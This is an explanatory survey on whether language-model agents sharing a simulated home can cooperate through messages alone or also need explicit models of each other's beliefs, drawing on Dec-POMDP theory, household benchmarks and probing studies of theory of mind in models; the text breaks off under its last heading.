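# Can language-model agents cooperate in a shared environment by talking alone, without explicit models of each other's beliefs?

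## The setting: several agents in one environment, each seeing part of it

An embodied agent is a program that acts through a simulated or real body, with a position, a limited view and actions that take time. Researchers now use large language models to control such agents, usually in simulated homes and often two to a home, and let them coordinate by messaging each other in ordinary language. Most of these systems keep no separate record of what each agent thinks the others believe. The question is whether the agents can cooperate by talking alone or also need such a record, an explicit model of each other's beliefs.

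In a simple example, two agents, Alice and Bob, must bring an apple to the kitchen. Alice is in the kitchen and has never entered the bedroom. Bob saw the apple on a bedroom table earlier and is now searching the living room for something else. Neither agent sees the whole house, a condition known as partial observability. Bob can prevent wasted effort with one sentence, but if both agents stay silent, Alice may search room after room for an apple that Bob could have located at once, or both may walk to the bedroom to fetch it.

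It is less clear what Bob needs to produce that sentence. Bob could announce every object on sight, without considering what Alice knows. Or Bob could record that Alice has not been in the bedroom, infer that Alice does not know where the apple is, and speak for that reason. The two methods give much the same result as long as messages take no time and nothing moves. The results differ when sending a message takes time that Bob could spend walking. They also differ if Bob announces the apple and later carries it off, because Alice's belief about where it is becomes outdated, and only an agent that keeps track of this has a reason to send a correction.

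### How a language model runs a body

A language model takes in and puts out text, so whatever the agent sees must first be converted to text. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a set of household tasks for a robot and a simulated human, stores each agent's knowledge in a world graph, which maps the rooms, the furniture in each room, and the objects on or in each piece of furniture. Software writes the graph out as a plain list, in which one line might place a vase on a certain kitchen cabinet. The model's prompt contains this list, the task, a description of every available action, and a history of the agent's actions.

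The model answers with a short piece of reasoning and then one high-level action, such as Explore[kitchen_1] or Pick[apple_0]. (The format goes by the name ReAct, for reasoning and acting.) Chang and colleagues restrict the model's output so that it can name only valid actions on objects the agent has observed. A separate program, called a skill, then carries the action out as a long series of small movements. When the skill ends, the simulator returns a line of text on whether the action worked, along with a fresh list of known objects, and the model chooses again. This renewed choice is called replanning. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, put the cycle into two lines:

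(Rₖ, aₖ) ~ LLM(Hₖ₋₁ ⊕ oₖ)

Hₖ = Hₖ₋₁ ⊕ oₖ ⊕ Rₖ ⊕ aₖ

Here oₖ is the observation at the k-th replanning, Rₖ the reasoning, aₖ the chosen action, H the prompt history, and ⊕ joins one text to the end of another. The history only grows. If the system keeps no other record, the model can draw conclusions about its partner only from this text, and it has to draw them again at every replanning.

Other systems implement the cycle differently. In *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023), ordinary code lists everything the agent could do next, and the model picks from the list. The names Alice and Bob come from this paper's prompts. In one example prompt, Alice is in the kitchen and sees Bob there holding an apple. One of her fourteen options is to send Bob a message proposing how to divide the search. The others are to explore a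 room, check one of the closed cupboards and appliances, or pick up a second apple.

Two features of the cycle make coordination hard. First, actions differ in length, so the agents seldom replan at the same moment. When Alice chooses an action, Bob is usually in the middle of one. Second, an agent's map goes out of date without the agent knowing. If Bob moves the apple while Alice is in another room, Alice's map still shows it in the old place. Zhang and colleagues note this problem in their own agent's memory.

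### The team as a decision problem

The standard formal model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the present actions. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, a paper whose journal version dates from 2004, extend the model with messages. For two agents their version has these parts:

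- S, a finite set of states of the world, with a starting state s⁰. One state might be: apple on the bedroom table, Alice in the kitchen, Bob in the living room.
- A₁ and A₂, the actions open to each agent.
- Σ, the set of possible messages, including a null message for an agent that has nothing to send.
- C_Σ, a function that gives the cost of each message. The null message costs nothing.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂.
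- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the reward. There is one reward for the whole team, so Alice gains nothing by beating Bob to the apple.
- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the observations each agent can have.
- O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability that agent 1 observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂ after that change of state.
- T, the number of steps available, if there is a limit.

Without Σ and C_Σ, what remains is the plain Dec-POMDP, in which agents can learn about each other only through what they see.

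A solution is a rule of behaviour, or policy, for each agent. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, split each policy in two:

δᵢᴬ : Ωᵢ* × Σ* → Aᵢ

δᵢ^Σ : Ωᵢ* × Σ* → Σ

The star stands for a sequence of any length. Both rules take as input everything agent i has observed and every message it has received. The first returns an action and the second returns a message. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, and computing that pair is extremely hard in the worst case.

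This definition does not represent what Alice thinks Bob believes. Her policy takes only her own history as input. An agent might well use its history to form beliefs about others before deciding what to do, and those beliefs could be useful. But the formalism does not require this step, and an agent that went straight from history to action could in principle do just as well. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model can manage without it.

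In the model just defined, the agents act, observe and then send a message, which arrives at once. Work on embodied agents usually treats a message as one more action instead. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines the action set as A = A_phy ∪ A_com, and at each step the agent takes either a physical action or a communicative one. A message arrives one step later, as part of the partner's next observation. An agent that sends a message therefore gives up walking or searching it could have done in that step. If Bob is standing beside the apple, it may be quicker for him to pick it up than to tell Alice where it is.

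### Who decides, and what a message costs

Under centralized control, a single planner chooses every agent's actions. Chang and colleagues include this as one of their conditions in PARTNR, where one language model receives complete information about the robot and the human and assigns an action to each, so there is no second planner to coordinate with. Under decentralized control, each agent has its own model, prompt and history. The question about partner beliefs applies only in this setting. PARTNR's decentralized prompt does mention that another agent is working on the same task and may already have picked up some of the objects.

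Agents under decentralized control can still share what they see. Szlatincsán and colleagues point out that in PARTNR's default setting for partial observability, the robot's map also includes what the human perceives. A robot in the kitchen would then learn of an apple in the bedroom as soon as the human saw it, with no message and no inference. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore update each agent's map only from its own field of view. The setting matters when interpreting any result from this benchmark, because agents that share observations have less need to talk.

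Sending a message can either take the place of an agent's action or accompany it. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) adds a message channel to PARTNR in both forms. In the first, sending a message is one of the actions the model can select when it replans, and an agent that sends one does not move in that turn. In the second, every reply from the model contains an action and, optionally, a message. In both forms, agents can read messages without giving up an action.

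*Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) recounts that if agents can exchange all their actions and observations perfectly and without penalty, the problem becomes a multiagent POMDP, which a single planner can handle using the agents' pooled observations. Messages written by a language model fall far short of that ideal because they can be vague or false, can leave out the fact that mattered, and may arrive after the partner has already acted.

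### Three simulated homes

Much of the evidence on this question comes from three environments. Zhang and colleagues introduced two of them by extending earlier challenges with a message channel.

Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH) runs on the simulator VirtualHome-Social. The agents do five types of housework: preparing afternoon tea, washing dishes, preparing a meal, putting away groceries and setting a dinner table. A task is a list of conditions with counts, for example two plates on the dinner table, and each task has three to five subgoals. In the symbolic version, an agent receives data on all objects in the room where it stands. In the visual version, it gets a colour image and a depth image from its own viewpoint. Closed containers hide their contents, so an agent that has walked through the kitchen may still not know that there is a cupcake in the cabinet. A message takes one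 time step and can be up to 500 characters long. The agents have 250 steps, and the main score is the average number of steps they need to finish. Zhang and colleagues' test set has only ten episodes, so small differences in score deserve little weight.

ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT) gives agents input that is closer to raw perception. Each agent sees colour and depth images from a forward-facing camera, and moves half a metre forward or turns fifteen degrees at a time. Ten target objects, either food or small belongings such as pens and purses, are spread around a home with several rooms, and the agents must carry as many as they can to a goal position, such as a bed, within 3,000 frames. An agent can carry two things at once. A container holds three objects, so it helps to find a basket early and to mention it to a partner whose hands are full. The score is the transport rate,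 the share of target objects that reach the goal. The test set has 24 episodes. The designers placed objects where common sense would expect them, such as food in kitchens, so a language model can often guess where to look without hearing from its partner. A good score is therefore not in itself evidence of good communication.

Neither score measures how much the second agent contributed. For this, Zhang and colleagues use efficiency improvement, written ΔM/M₀, which is the difference cooperation makes to the main score, divided by the larger of the main scores with and without cooperation.

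PARTNR is much larger, with 100,000 tasks in ordinary language set in 60 simulated houses. It runs in Habitat 3.0, a simulator for robots and humanoid figures in homes, and its validation set has 1,000 episodes. In some tasks either agent can do any part in any order. Others restrict where objects go relative to each other, the order of the steps, or which agent can do them, since only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's list of actions, the humanoid can do everything the robot can, so only the robot strictly depends on its partner. They infer from the difference in abilities that neither agent can solve the tasks alone, which is too strong. Under partial observability both agents know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the objects. The original benchmark gives them no way to send messages.

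A short program checks each PARTNR task against a list of propositions. If the instruction is to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves, the program tests whether the two were ever side by side, whether they ended up on the shelves, and whether the agents did these things in the right order. Percent complete is the share of propositions the agents satisfied, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which they satisfied all of them. Simulation steps measure how long the agents took. Chang and colleagues stop an episode at 20,000 steps, or when an agent under decentralized control has replanned 50 times. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür allow 10,000 steps.

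Success rate and step count can change independently, and step count is often the better measure of coordination. When either agent could do the whole job alone, two agents that ignore each other may still finish, but they take more steps because both search the same rooms.

Most of the relevant PARTNR experiments use oracle skills, which carry out actions with the help of the simulator's own data, so a command to pick up a cup does not fail because the gripper missed it. A learned skill instead uses a neural network to drive the robot's base and arm from a depth camera, and it sometimes fails. The simulator usually also supplies the name and position of each visible object. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür explain that they want to study coordination, not motor control. Zhang and colleagues' system similarly uses a path-finding program and fixed rules for handling objects, but its perception in TDW-MAT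 relies on a trained image-recognition network that can make mistakes.

A real robot would often need to tell its partner that it had dropped the cup or could not open the drawer, but agents with oracle skills have few such failures to report. Their actions can still fail when their information is out of date. For example, Alice may reach for an apple without knowing that Bob carried it off a minute ago.

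## What counts as a belief model and as perspective-taking

Suppose Alice and Bob both see an apple on the bedroom table. Alice leaves for the kitchen, and while she is away Bob moves the apple to a shelf in the living room. If Alice later reaches for the apple on the table, she has a false belief about where it is, and Bob may or may not have allowed for that. To distinguish Alice's false belief from Bob's allowance for it, let p be the statement that the apple is on the bedroom table and q the statement that it is on the living-room shelf, and write B_a(p) for "Alice believes p" and B_b(p) for "Bob believes p".

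| Term | Form | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| World belief | B_a(p) | Alice takes the apple to be on the table, which is false. |
| World belief | B_b(q) | Bob takes it to be on the shelf, which is true. |
| First-order partner belief | B_b(B_a(p)) | Bob takes Alice to believe that it is still on the table, which is true. |
| First-order partner belief | B_a(B_b(p)) | Alice takes Bob to believe the same, which is false. |
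| Second-order partner belief | B_b(B_a(B_b(p))) | Bob takes Alice to think that he still believes it is on the table, which is true. |

Bob's first-order partner belief gives him a reason to send a correction. He infers from his second-order partner belief that Alice has no reason to ask a question, so he cannot wait for one.

A partner can also have no belief about something. In the earlier example, Alice had never entered the bedroom and believed neither p nor its opposite, so Bob needed to believe that Alice did not believe p, written B_b(¬B_a(p)). Agents in the simulated homes usually start a task with this kind of ignorance. A false belief requires something more, such as an unseen move or an outdated message.

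Papers number the orders of belief differently. Some call a belief about the world zero-order, which matches the table. But *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) counts "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue" as second-order, although it has the form B_a(B_b(p)). In that paper, the language model reads the story from outside, so attributing a belief to Anna is already one step. When the language model acts as Anna, that step isn't needed. From here on, a belief's order is the number of beliefs nested inside the agent's own, so B_a(B_b(p)) is first-order.

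### The false-belief test

The moved apple is a household version of a test that psychologists use to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, in children. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes a version in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will expect to find it. A child who says where the marble really is gets the answer wrong. If Sally had watched the move, the same answer would be right, and nobody could tell whether the child had considered Sally's view.

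Language models pass the standard false-belief tests, which are common in their training text, but have done worse on altered versions. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with stories that vary who enters, leaves, talks and moves things. On stories selected to be hard, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B 0%. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, and adults also fail some altered versions. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* and found that sensitivity to what a character could know increases with model size.

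To pass the Sally-Anne test without a shortcut, a model has to infer what Sally believes from what she saw. This is perspective-taking, which means working out what another agent can see, knows or lacks, as distinct from what one knows oneself. Bob doesn't need it if Alice messages him that she thinks the apple is in the bedroom, because he only has to remember what she said. If she says nothing, he has to infer her belief from where she has been.

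Steele and colleagues separated these two routes experimentally. In one set of stories, two characters each paint a cup a different colour, and an observer sees only one of them do it. Swapping which painter the observer sees changed the belief that the model Qwen2.5-7B attributed to the observer in 99% of cases. When the story stated the belief outright, adding a remark about what each character had seen made no difference. Perspective-taking is thus a process that may last only a moment, whereas a belief model is a representation the agent keeps.

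### Memory, visible state, belief and prediction

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, distinguish a physical world model, which covers objects and how they move, from a mental world model, which also covers what others think and want. Descriptions of actual systems need a finer division. Just after the move, Bob's software might hold any of these:

- a memory of the world: the apple is on the living-room shelf;
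- a record of Alice's visible state: she is in the kitchen with empty hands, and was last in the bedroom at step 12;
- a model of what Alice believes: the apple is on the bedroom table;
- a prediction of what Alice will do: walk to the bedroom.

A record of Alice's visible state often supplies evidence about her beliefs and is easily mistaken for a model of them, but some part of the system still has to infer what she believes. If Bob moved the apple at step 30 and Alice was last in the bedroom at step 12, it follows that she thinks the apple is where it was before, provided that nobody has told her about the move. Her visible state doesn't show whether anyone has, because she looks the same standing in the kitchen either way.

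Bob can also predict Alice's actions without representing her beliefs. If she has gone from the kitchen to the bedroom five times, he can predict a sixth trip from habit alone. He could use that prediction to stay out of her way, but not to decide what to put in a message. Conversely, Alice may believe that the apple is on the table and still wash the dishes, because her actions also depend on what she wants.

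Even in plain question-answering, language models have been better at identifying a character's belief than at predicting what the character will do. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested both on BigToM, a set of short stories with two-option questions. In the false-belief stories, GPT-4 chose the right belief 98% of the time and the right next action 81% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 69% and 19%. These models are old, but the drop shows why a correct answer about belief should not be counted as a correct prediction of behaviour.

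### When a belief model is explicit

An explicit belief model is a separate, readable record of beliefs that the system updates and consults when it plans or speaks. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a language model plus the program around it, and liken its external memory to a notebook that a person consults so reliably that it becomes part of how the person thinks. On this view, the record can be a map or a notes file kept outside the network, where anyone can inspect it. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that prompt a language model to use whatever social inference it already has from methods that build a mental model as a separate structure.

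Four borderline cases test the definition.

A **chat log in the prompt** is only evidence about beliefs. Suppose Bob tells Alice that the apple is on the bedroom table, then moves it to the living room. His message stays in the log, and nothing marks Alice's belief as out of date. Bob's language model has to infer that each time from the message and his later action. The log comes closer to a belief model when it also keeps the agent's own reasoning, as the ReAct format does. If Bob once wrote that Alice does not know about the move, his later prompts contain a readable record of what she believes, but no procedure revises it when she walks into the living room and sees the apple.

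Whether a memory slot for the "state of others" counts as a belief model depends on what it holds and how the system uses it. CoELA, the agent that Zhang and colleagues built, has such a slot. If the slot holds only Alice's location and what she is carrying, it is a record of her visible state. It would become a belief model if it also held an entry such as "has not seen the living-room shelf", and the system kept that entry current and used it.

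A shared board records facts about the world. The agents don't need a belief model for what is posted there if both must read every line before they act and each can rely on the other to do so. The posted facts are then common ground, meaning information that the partners share and take each other to share. But if Alice may be halfway through a task and behind on her reading, Bob again needs to know what she has seen. A board that logged who had read each line would count as a thin belief model if the agents used the log to check what their partner had seen.

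Researchers can sometimes recover a character's belief from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A belief found only there does not count as an explicit model, because the agent's planning program cannot look it up. But this case matters most to the question of what an agent without an explicit model might still have.

### What probing shows

Whether to call a pattern of activations a "belief" is partly a dispute about words. The 2021 paper *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* borrows Daniel Dennett's view that one might as well call a raccoon's inner state a belief, since people accurately predict what animals do by working out what they believe. Steele and colleagues mention stricter philosophical criteria, including accuracy, coherence and use, but take no position on whether language models meet them. The experiments bear most directly on the criterion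 of use.

Zhu and colleagues did the early work. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. One version has Noor see the swap and the other does not. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk, and labelled the statement twice: true or false according to Noor, and true or false according to an all-knowing observer. They then recorded activations from Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each head they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of the form

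ŷ = σ(xW + b)

Here x is the head's activations, W and b are the weights and offset that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability that the statement is true. Probes on many heads could predict what the observer would say. For Noor, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

Decoding of this kind shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. Mistral-7B answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly, although probes could recover the character's belief from some of its attention heads far more often than that. A probe can also learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the network, though a linear probe has less capacity to do this than a complex one. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of both problems.

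Steering tests whether a model uses its internal representation of beliefs when it answers. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of selected heads along a chosen direction while the model answered. Random directions had little effect, and so did the direction for Noor's belief alone. A direction that stood for "true for Noor, false for the observer" raised Mistral's false-belief score from 33% to 66% and lowered its true-belief score from 95% to 85%, but the share of stories on which it got both versions right still rose from 31% to 58%. DeepSeek-7B's false-belief score also rose, from 47% to 74%, but its true-belief score fell from 73% to 63%, and the share with both right rose only from 37% to 38%. DeepSeek-7B's change looks more like a new bias towards the false-belief answer than better tracking of who saw what.

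*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) is similarly hard to interpret. Chulo and Joshi steered Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 BigToM stories and used probes for 45 "cognitive actions" to see what changed inside the model. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, while the probe readings for emotion went up and those for analysis went down. They conclude that emotional understanding mediates the improvement, but changes that merely occurred together are weak evidence for that. Their scoring compares the probability of a right answer with that of a wrong one, so chance is 50% and the steered model still scored below it.

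In a later study, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in more detail. They gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container, then swapped parts of the model's activations between matched stories to see which swaps changed the answer. The model first links each character, object and content by their order of appearance. When a question arrives, it uses those links to look back at the right place in the text and retrieve the content. If the story mentions that Bob can observe Carla, a further lookback adds what Carla did to what Bob believes. The model therefore stores the information needed to reconstruct a belief and finishes the reconstruction when the question arrives. This works for a test that always ends in a question, but an agent choosing its next action may never be asked one.

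Steele and colleagues found that a language model stores a belief and the corresponding fact in the same part of its activations. If Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, the part that controls the colour in an answer about Anna also controls the colour in an answer about reality. A separate part, active where the question ends, selects between the two. A linear probe on the colour words could still distinguish believed colours from real ones perfectly, even though the part controlling the answer did not carry that distinction there. A researcher using only a probe would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model stores beliefs and facts separately.

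Such machinery also need not be specific to minds. In Qwen2.5-14B, Sahin and colleagues identified attention heads that respond when a representation no longer matches the world. Mostly the same heads responded to a person with an outdated belief, a photograph taken before an object moved, and a copied Python list whose original had since changed. Steering with the direction found for photographs shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than steering with the direction found for beliefs did. Relying on such general machinery would not handicap Bob, since Alice's belief about the apple is also an outdated copy. But an agent in a shared home must also track a character's beliefs through a series of observations and messages, and keep Alice's outdated copy separate from Bob's. Sahin and colleagues tested neither ability, because their short stories each involved a single change.

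An agent without an explicit belief model in the program around its network may therefore still represent its partner's beliefs, because the network may compute that representation from its prompt. But even if a probe finds that a network represents beliefs when it reads a story, the same network may not take its partner's beliefs into account when it steers a body through a house.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

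Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper whose full title declares theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" for language models, separate two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict others, whether the prediction concerns their actions or the beliefs behind them. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Over T steps they measure the first by a loss and the second by a regret:

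L_literal = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Δ_functional = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

In the loss, a₁ to a_T are the partner's actual actions and â₁ to â_T are the predicted ones. The function φ can translate actions into something more abstract, such as beliefs, and D measures how far apart the two results are. In the regret, r*ₜ is the reward the best possible response to this partner would earn at step t, and rₜ is the reward the agent earned. The regret formula doesn't include predictions, so an agent can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

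Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win counts 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play has a regret of about 1 point per round. LLAMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97. Its regret would have been 0.05 if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions. Mixtral 8x7B showed the same gap between prediction and play in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which the players gain by coordinating.

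This is why Riemer and colleagues object to question-answering tests and want benchmarks in which the model has to interact with a partner. Testers assume that a person who can say what Sally believes will use that knowledge when dealing with her. Language models do not reliably apply a conclusion from one task to another, so a test that only asks questions measures only the literal ability.

In a further experiment, they wrote the opponent's next move into LLAMA-3 70B's prompt, so the model did not have to infer it. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning algorithm that started without knowing the payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes, the figures were 1.34 and 0.21. A stronger instruction to maximize reward narrowed the gap but did not close it. This matters for explicit belief models because a language model may fail to act on correct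 information about its partner even when that information is in its prompt.

A model can also play well without reliably predicting its opponent's moves. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the learning algorithm against the repetitive Rock, Paper, Scissors opponent, though it predicted the opponent's move only 64% of the time. Riemer and colleagues hold that functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of the partner, since methods with and without one can produce the same behaviour. The Dec-POMDP framework does not require an explicit partner model either.

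All these players date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are no guide to current models. The games also don't test reasoning about false beliefs. An opponent that always plays Rock has a habit but no false belief, so the games test whether a player can use a prediction to choose its own move. For agents in a shared home, literal and functional theory of mind need narrower definitions. If Bob has moved the apple from the bedroom table without Alice knowing, he shows literal theory of mind by answering "on the bedroom table" when asked where she thinks it is. He shows functional theory of mind by telling her, unprompted, that he has moved it, or by bringing it to her because that is quicker.

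When an agent answers correctly about its partner but doesn't act accordingly, van Duijn and colleagues see three possible explanations: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it has the representation but doesn't connect it to its choice of action. They favour the second explanation to the extent that models often do better when told to predict the partner first. In Riemer and colleagues' games, a large gap remained even after that instruction, which points towards the third. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a probing and steering study of six models, similarly reports in its subtitle that models represent a speaker's intentions more reliably than they act on them.

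Each explanation suggests a different repair. If Bob's model only fails to consider Alice unprompted, adding one question to his prompt might be enough. If it cannot work out what she believes, something else has to do that for him. If it does not connect her beliefs to his actions, he might not use even a perfect record of them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment that could help decide between these explanations. Researchers would alter the belief that a network represents while agents play a cooperative game such as Hanabi, then check whether the agents' moves change. They knew of no one who had done this.

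## The argument that communication makes belief models unnecessary

If Alice and Bob each reported everything they saw at the moment they saw it, Bob would have no use for a separate record of what Alice believes. Anything he knew about the apple she would know as well, so he could consult his own beliefs and get hers right. The theory of planning has a precise version of this idea, which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give as a reason to expect that talking should help household agents. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

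1. Planning for two or more agents with separate observations is, in the worst case, far harder than planning for one.
2. If the agents share all their observations at once and free of charge, they have the same information.
3. Agents with the same information can plan as one agent.
4. An agent in such a team needs no model of its partner's beliefs, because they match its own.

Agents that can share everything instantly and without penalty don't seem to need explicit models of each other's beliefs. The argument's weak point is extending this to agents that can send each other text.

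### The complexity results

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. Problems in the class P take polynomial time, which often grows slowly enough to be manageable. Problems in PSPACE need a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time, since a program can keep reusing the same memory. For problems in NEXP, a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

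In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which dates from 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied how hard it is to decide whether a team has policies that earn at least a given reward within a given number of steps. Earlier work had shown that this problem is PSPACE-complete for a single agent with incomplete observations. It is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with separate observations (the Dec-POMDP case), so no polynomial-time method can solve it, and an exact method will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

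The difficulty comes from having to choose the agents' policies together. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two things at every step, for ten steps. Alice can then have 2,046 different histories, and her policy must assign an action to each. With two actions available, she has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies. A lone agent would have just as many, but it could choose the best action for each history separately. Alice can't, because her best action depends on what Bob will do, which depends on what he has seen. Their policies therefore have to fit each other across every combination of histories.

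The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent chooses a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if they have agreed on a consistent tiling of the whole grid, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete. If they could tell each other their squares, they would only have to find two tiles that fit.

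*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; originally from 2002) proves that, in the general problem, agents can do no better than report every observation when messages carry no penalty. An agent that has heard everything can work out what its partner would have said under any other scheme and act on that, so the extra information never hurts. The team then has one shared history, and a single planner could choose every action from it.

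| What the pooled observations reveal | No messages | Messages may cost something | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state of the world | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Only part of it | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, and treats that jump as the formal justification for systems that make observations public. But agents in a home usually belong in the middle column, where messages are costly. Goldman and Zilberstein explain that planning with costly messages is as hard in the worst case as planning with none, because the cost may be so high that agents should never communicate. This is true even though every exchange in their model reveals the full state.

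All these theorems concern the worst-case difficulty of finding the best possible policy. A language model doesn't compute such a policy, so the results are only a loose guide to how well it will do. They don't favour belief models either, since a written record of Alice's beliefs would leave a silent team's planning problem just as hard. Because the theorems compare silence with perfect communication, the case for talking alone depends on how close real messages come to being free, complete, true, understood and received.

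### What a message costs

Suppose that the apple is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and that Alice needs 10 steps to search a room. She finds it after 10, 20, 30 or 40 steps, or 25 on average. If Bob tells her the right room, she needs only 10. His message saves 15 steps if she didn't know where the apple was, and nothing if she did. Let q be the probability that she already knows, and let the message take 3 steps of Bob's time. If a step of his time is worth as much as a step of hers, the message pays when

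15(1 − q) > 3

that is, when q is below 0.8. Bob can't apply this rule without some estimate of what Alice knows.

If Bob always knew whether Alice knew, he would speak only when it helped and would save the team 12(1 − q) steps on average. Without that knowledge, he could always speak, which saves 15(1 − q) − 3 steps, or never speak, which saves none. Compared with the better of these two rules, perfect knowledge of whether Alice knows saves 3q more steps when q is below 0.8 and 12(1 − q) more when it is above, so the gain is never more than 2.4 steps. If messages take one step, as in C-WAH, the gain is always less than one step. Because messages take time, Bob has a reason to track what Alice knows, but in a search like this one the reason is weak unless each message takes many steps or there are a great many of them.

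Telling a partner where an object is saves more steps when she has a false belief about its location than when she has no idea. If Bob has moved the apple to one of the other three rooms and Alice still thinks it is in the bedroom, she will take 10 steps to get there and then another 20 on average to find it. A correction saves her 20 steps, compared with 15 if she had no idea where to look. Bob would never send it if his rule were to announce each object the first time he sees it, but he would if his rule were to announce every object he moves, and neither rule requires a model of Alice.

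Designers built rules of this kind into teams of agents long before language models. In STEAM, a system that Pynadath and Tambe analyse, an agent that sees that the team has reached its goal tells the others if

τ · C_mt > C_c

Here τ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, C_mt is the cost of the resulting confusion, and C_c is the cost of the message. This is Bob's rule with τ in place of 1 − q. But τ is a number in STEAM's description of the task, and the agents don't infer it from what a particular teammate has seen. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to send too many messages in a significant range of settings. Their exact rule for the same decision sums over everything the team might have seen and believed, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

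In another approach, by Goldman and Zilberstein, agents work separately and exchange all their information at times an algorithm has chosen in advance. If each agent has its own goal between exchanges, planning takes time polynomial in the number of states. Bob's estimate of what Alice knows could therefore come from a schedule or a constant set by the designer, or his language model could infer it from the prompt each time. Because messages use resources, such an estimate is useful, but this doesn't show that Bob needs an explicit belief model.

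### Complete and true messages

An agent that shares all its observations has to report failed searches as well as finds. If Bob tells Alice that he has searched the living room and found nothing, she has three rooms left, and her expected search falls from 25 steps to 20. Because a message takes 3 steps, the report saves time on average only if q, the probability that Alice already knows, is below 0.4. Bob has to be more confident that Alice lacks a piece of information when it would save her fewer steps.

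Goldman and Zilberstein prove that when every message carries the same penalty and the pooled observations reveal the full state, no other vocabulary does better than plain observations. The result no longer holds if shorter messages carry a smaller penalty. Two robots trying to meet may then do better to send one coordinate than two. Agents that write in English are in much the same position, because they can't describe a whole house in every message. They have to choose what to include, and the best choice depends on what the partner doesn't know.

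The theorems also assume that a report matches what the sender saw. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's experiments, however, most of the objects agents mentioned were ones neither had observed. Suppose Bob names the right room with probability r and otherwise names one of the other three at random. Alice goes where he says, then searches the remaining rooms if he was wrong. She needs 10 steps if he is right and 30 if he is wrong. The message itself takes 3 steps, so it helps an ignorant partner only if r is above 0.4.

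A model of Bob's beliefs might help Alice judge his reports, although a model of Alice's beliefs would not make those reports any truer. If she knows that he has never entered the bedroom, she can discount what he tells her about it. Transcripts from *AgentsNet* (2025), a benchmark in which language models solve problems by messaging their neighbours in a network, show that agents generally accepted what they were told. This usually helped them coordinate, but sometimes they failed to question a mistake.

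### Messages the partner understands

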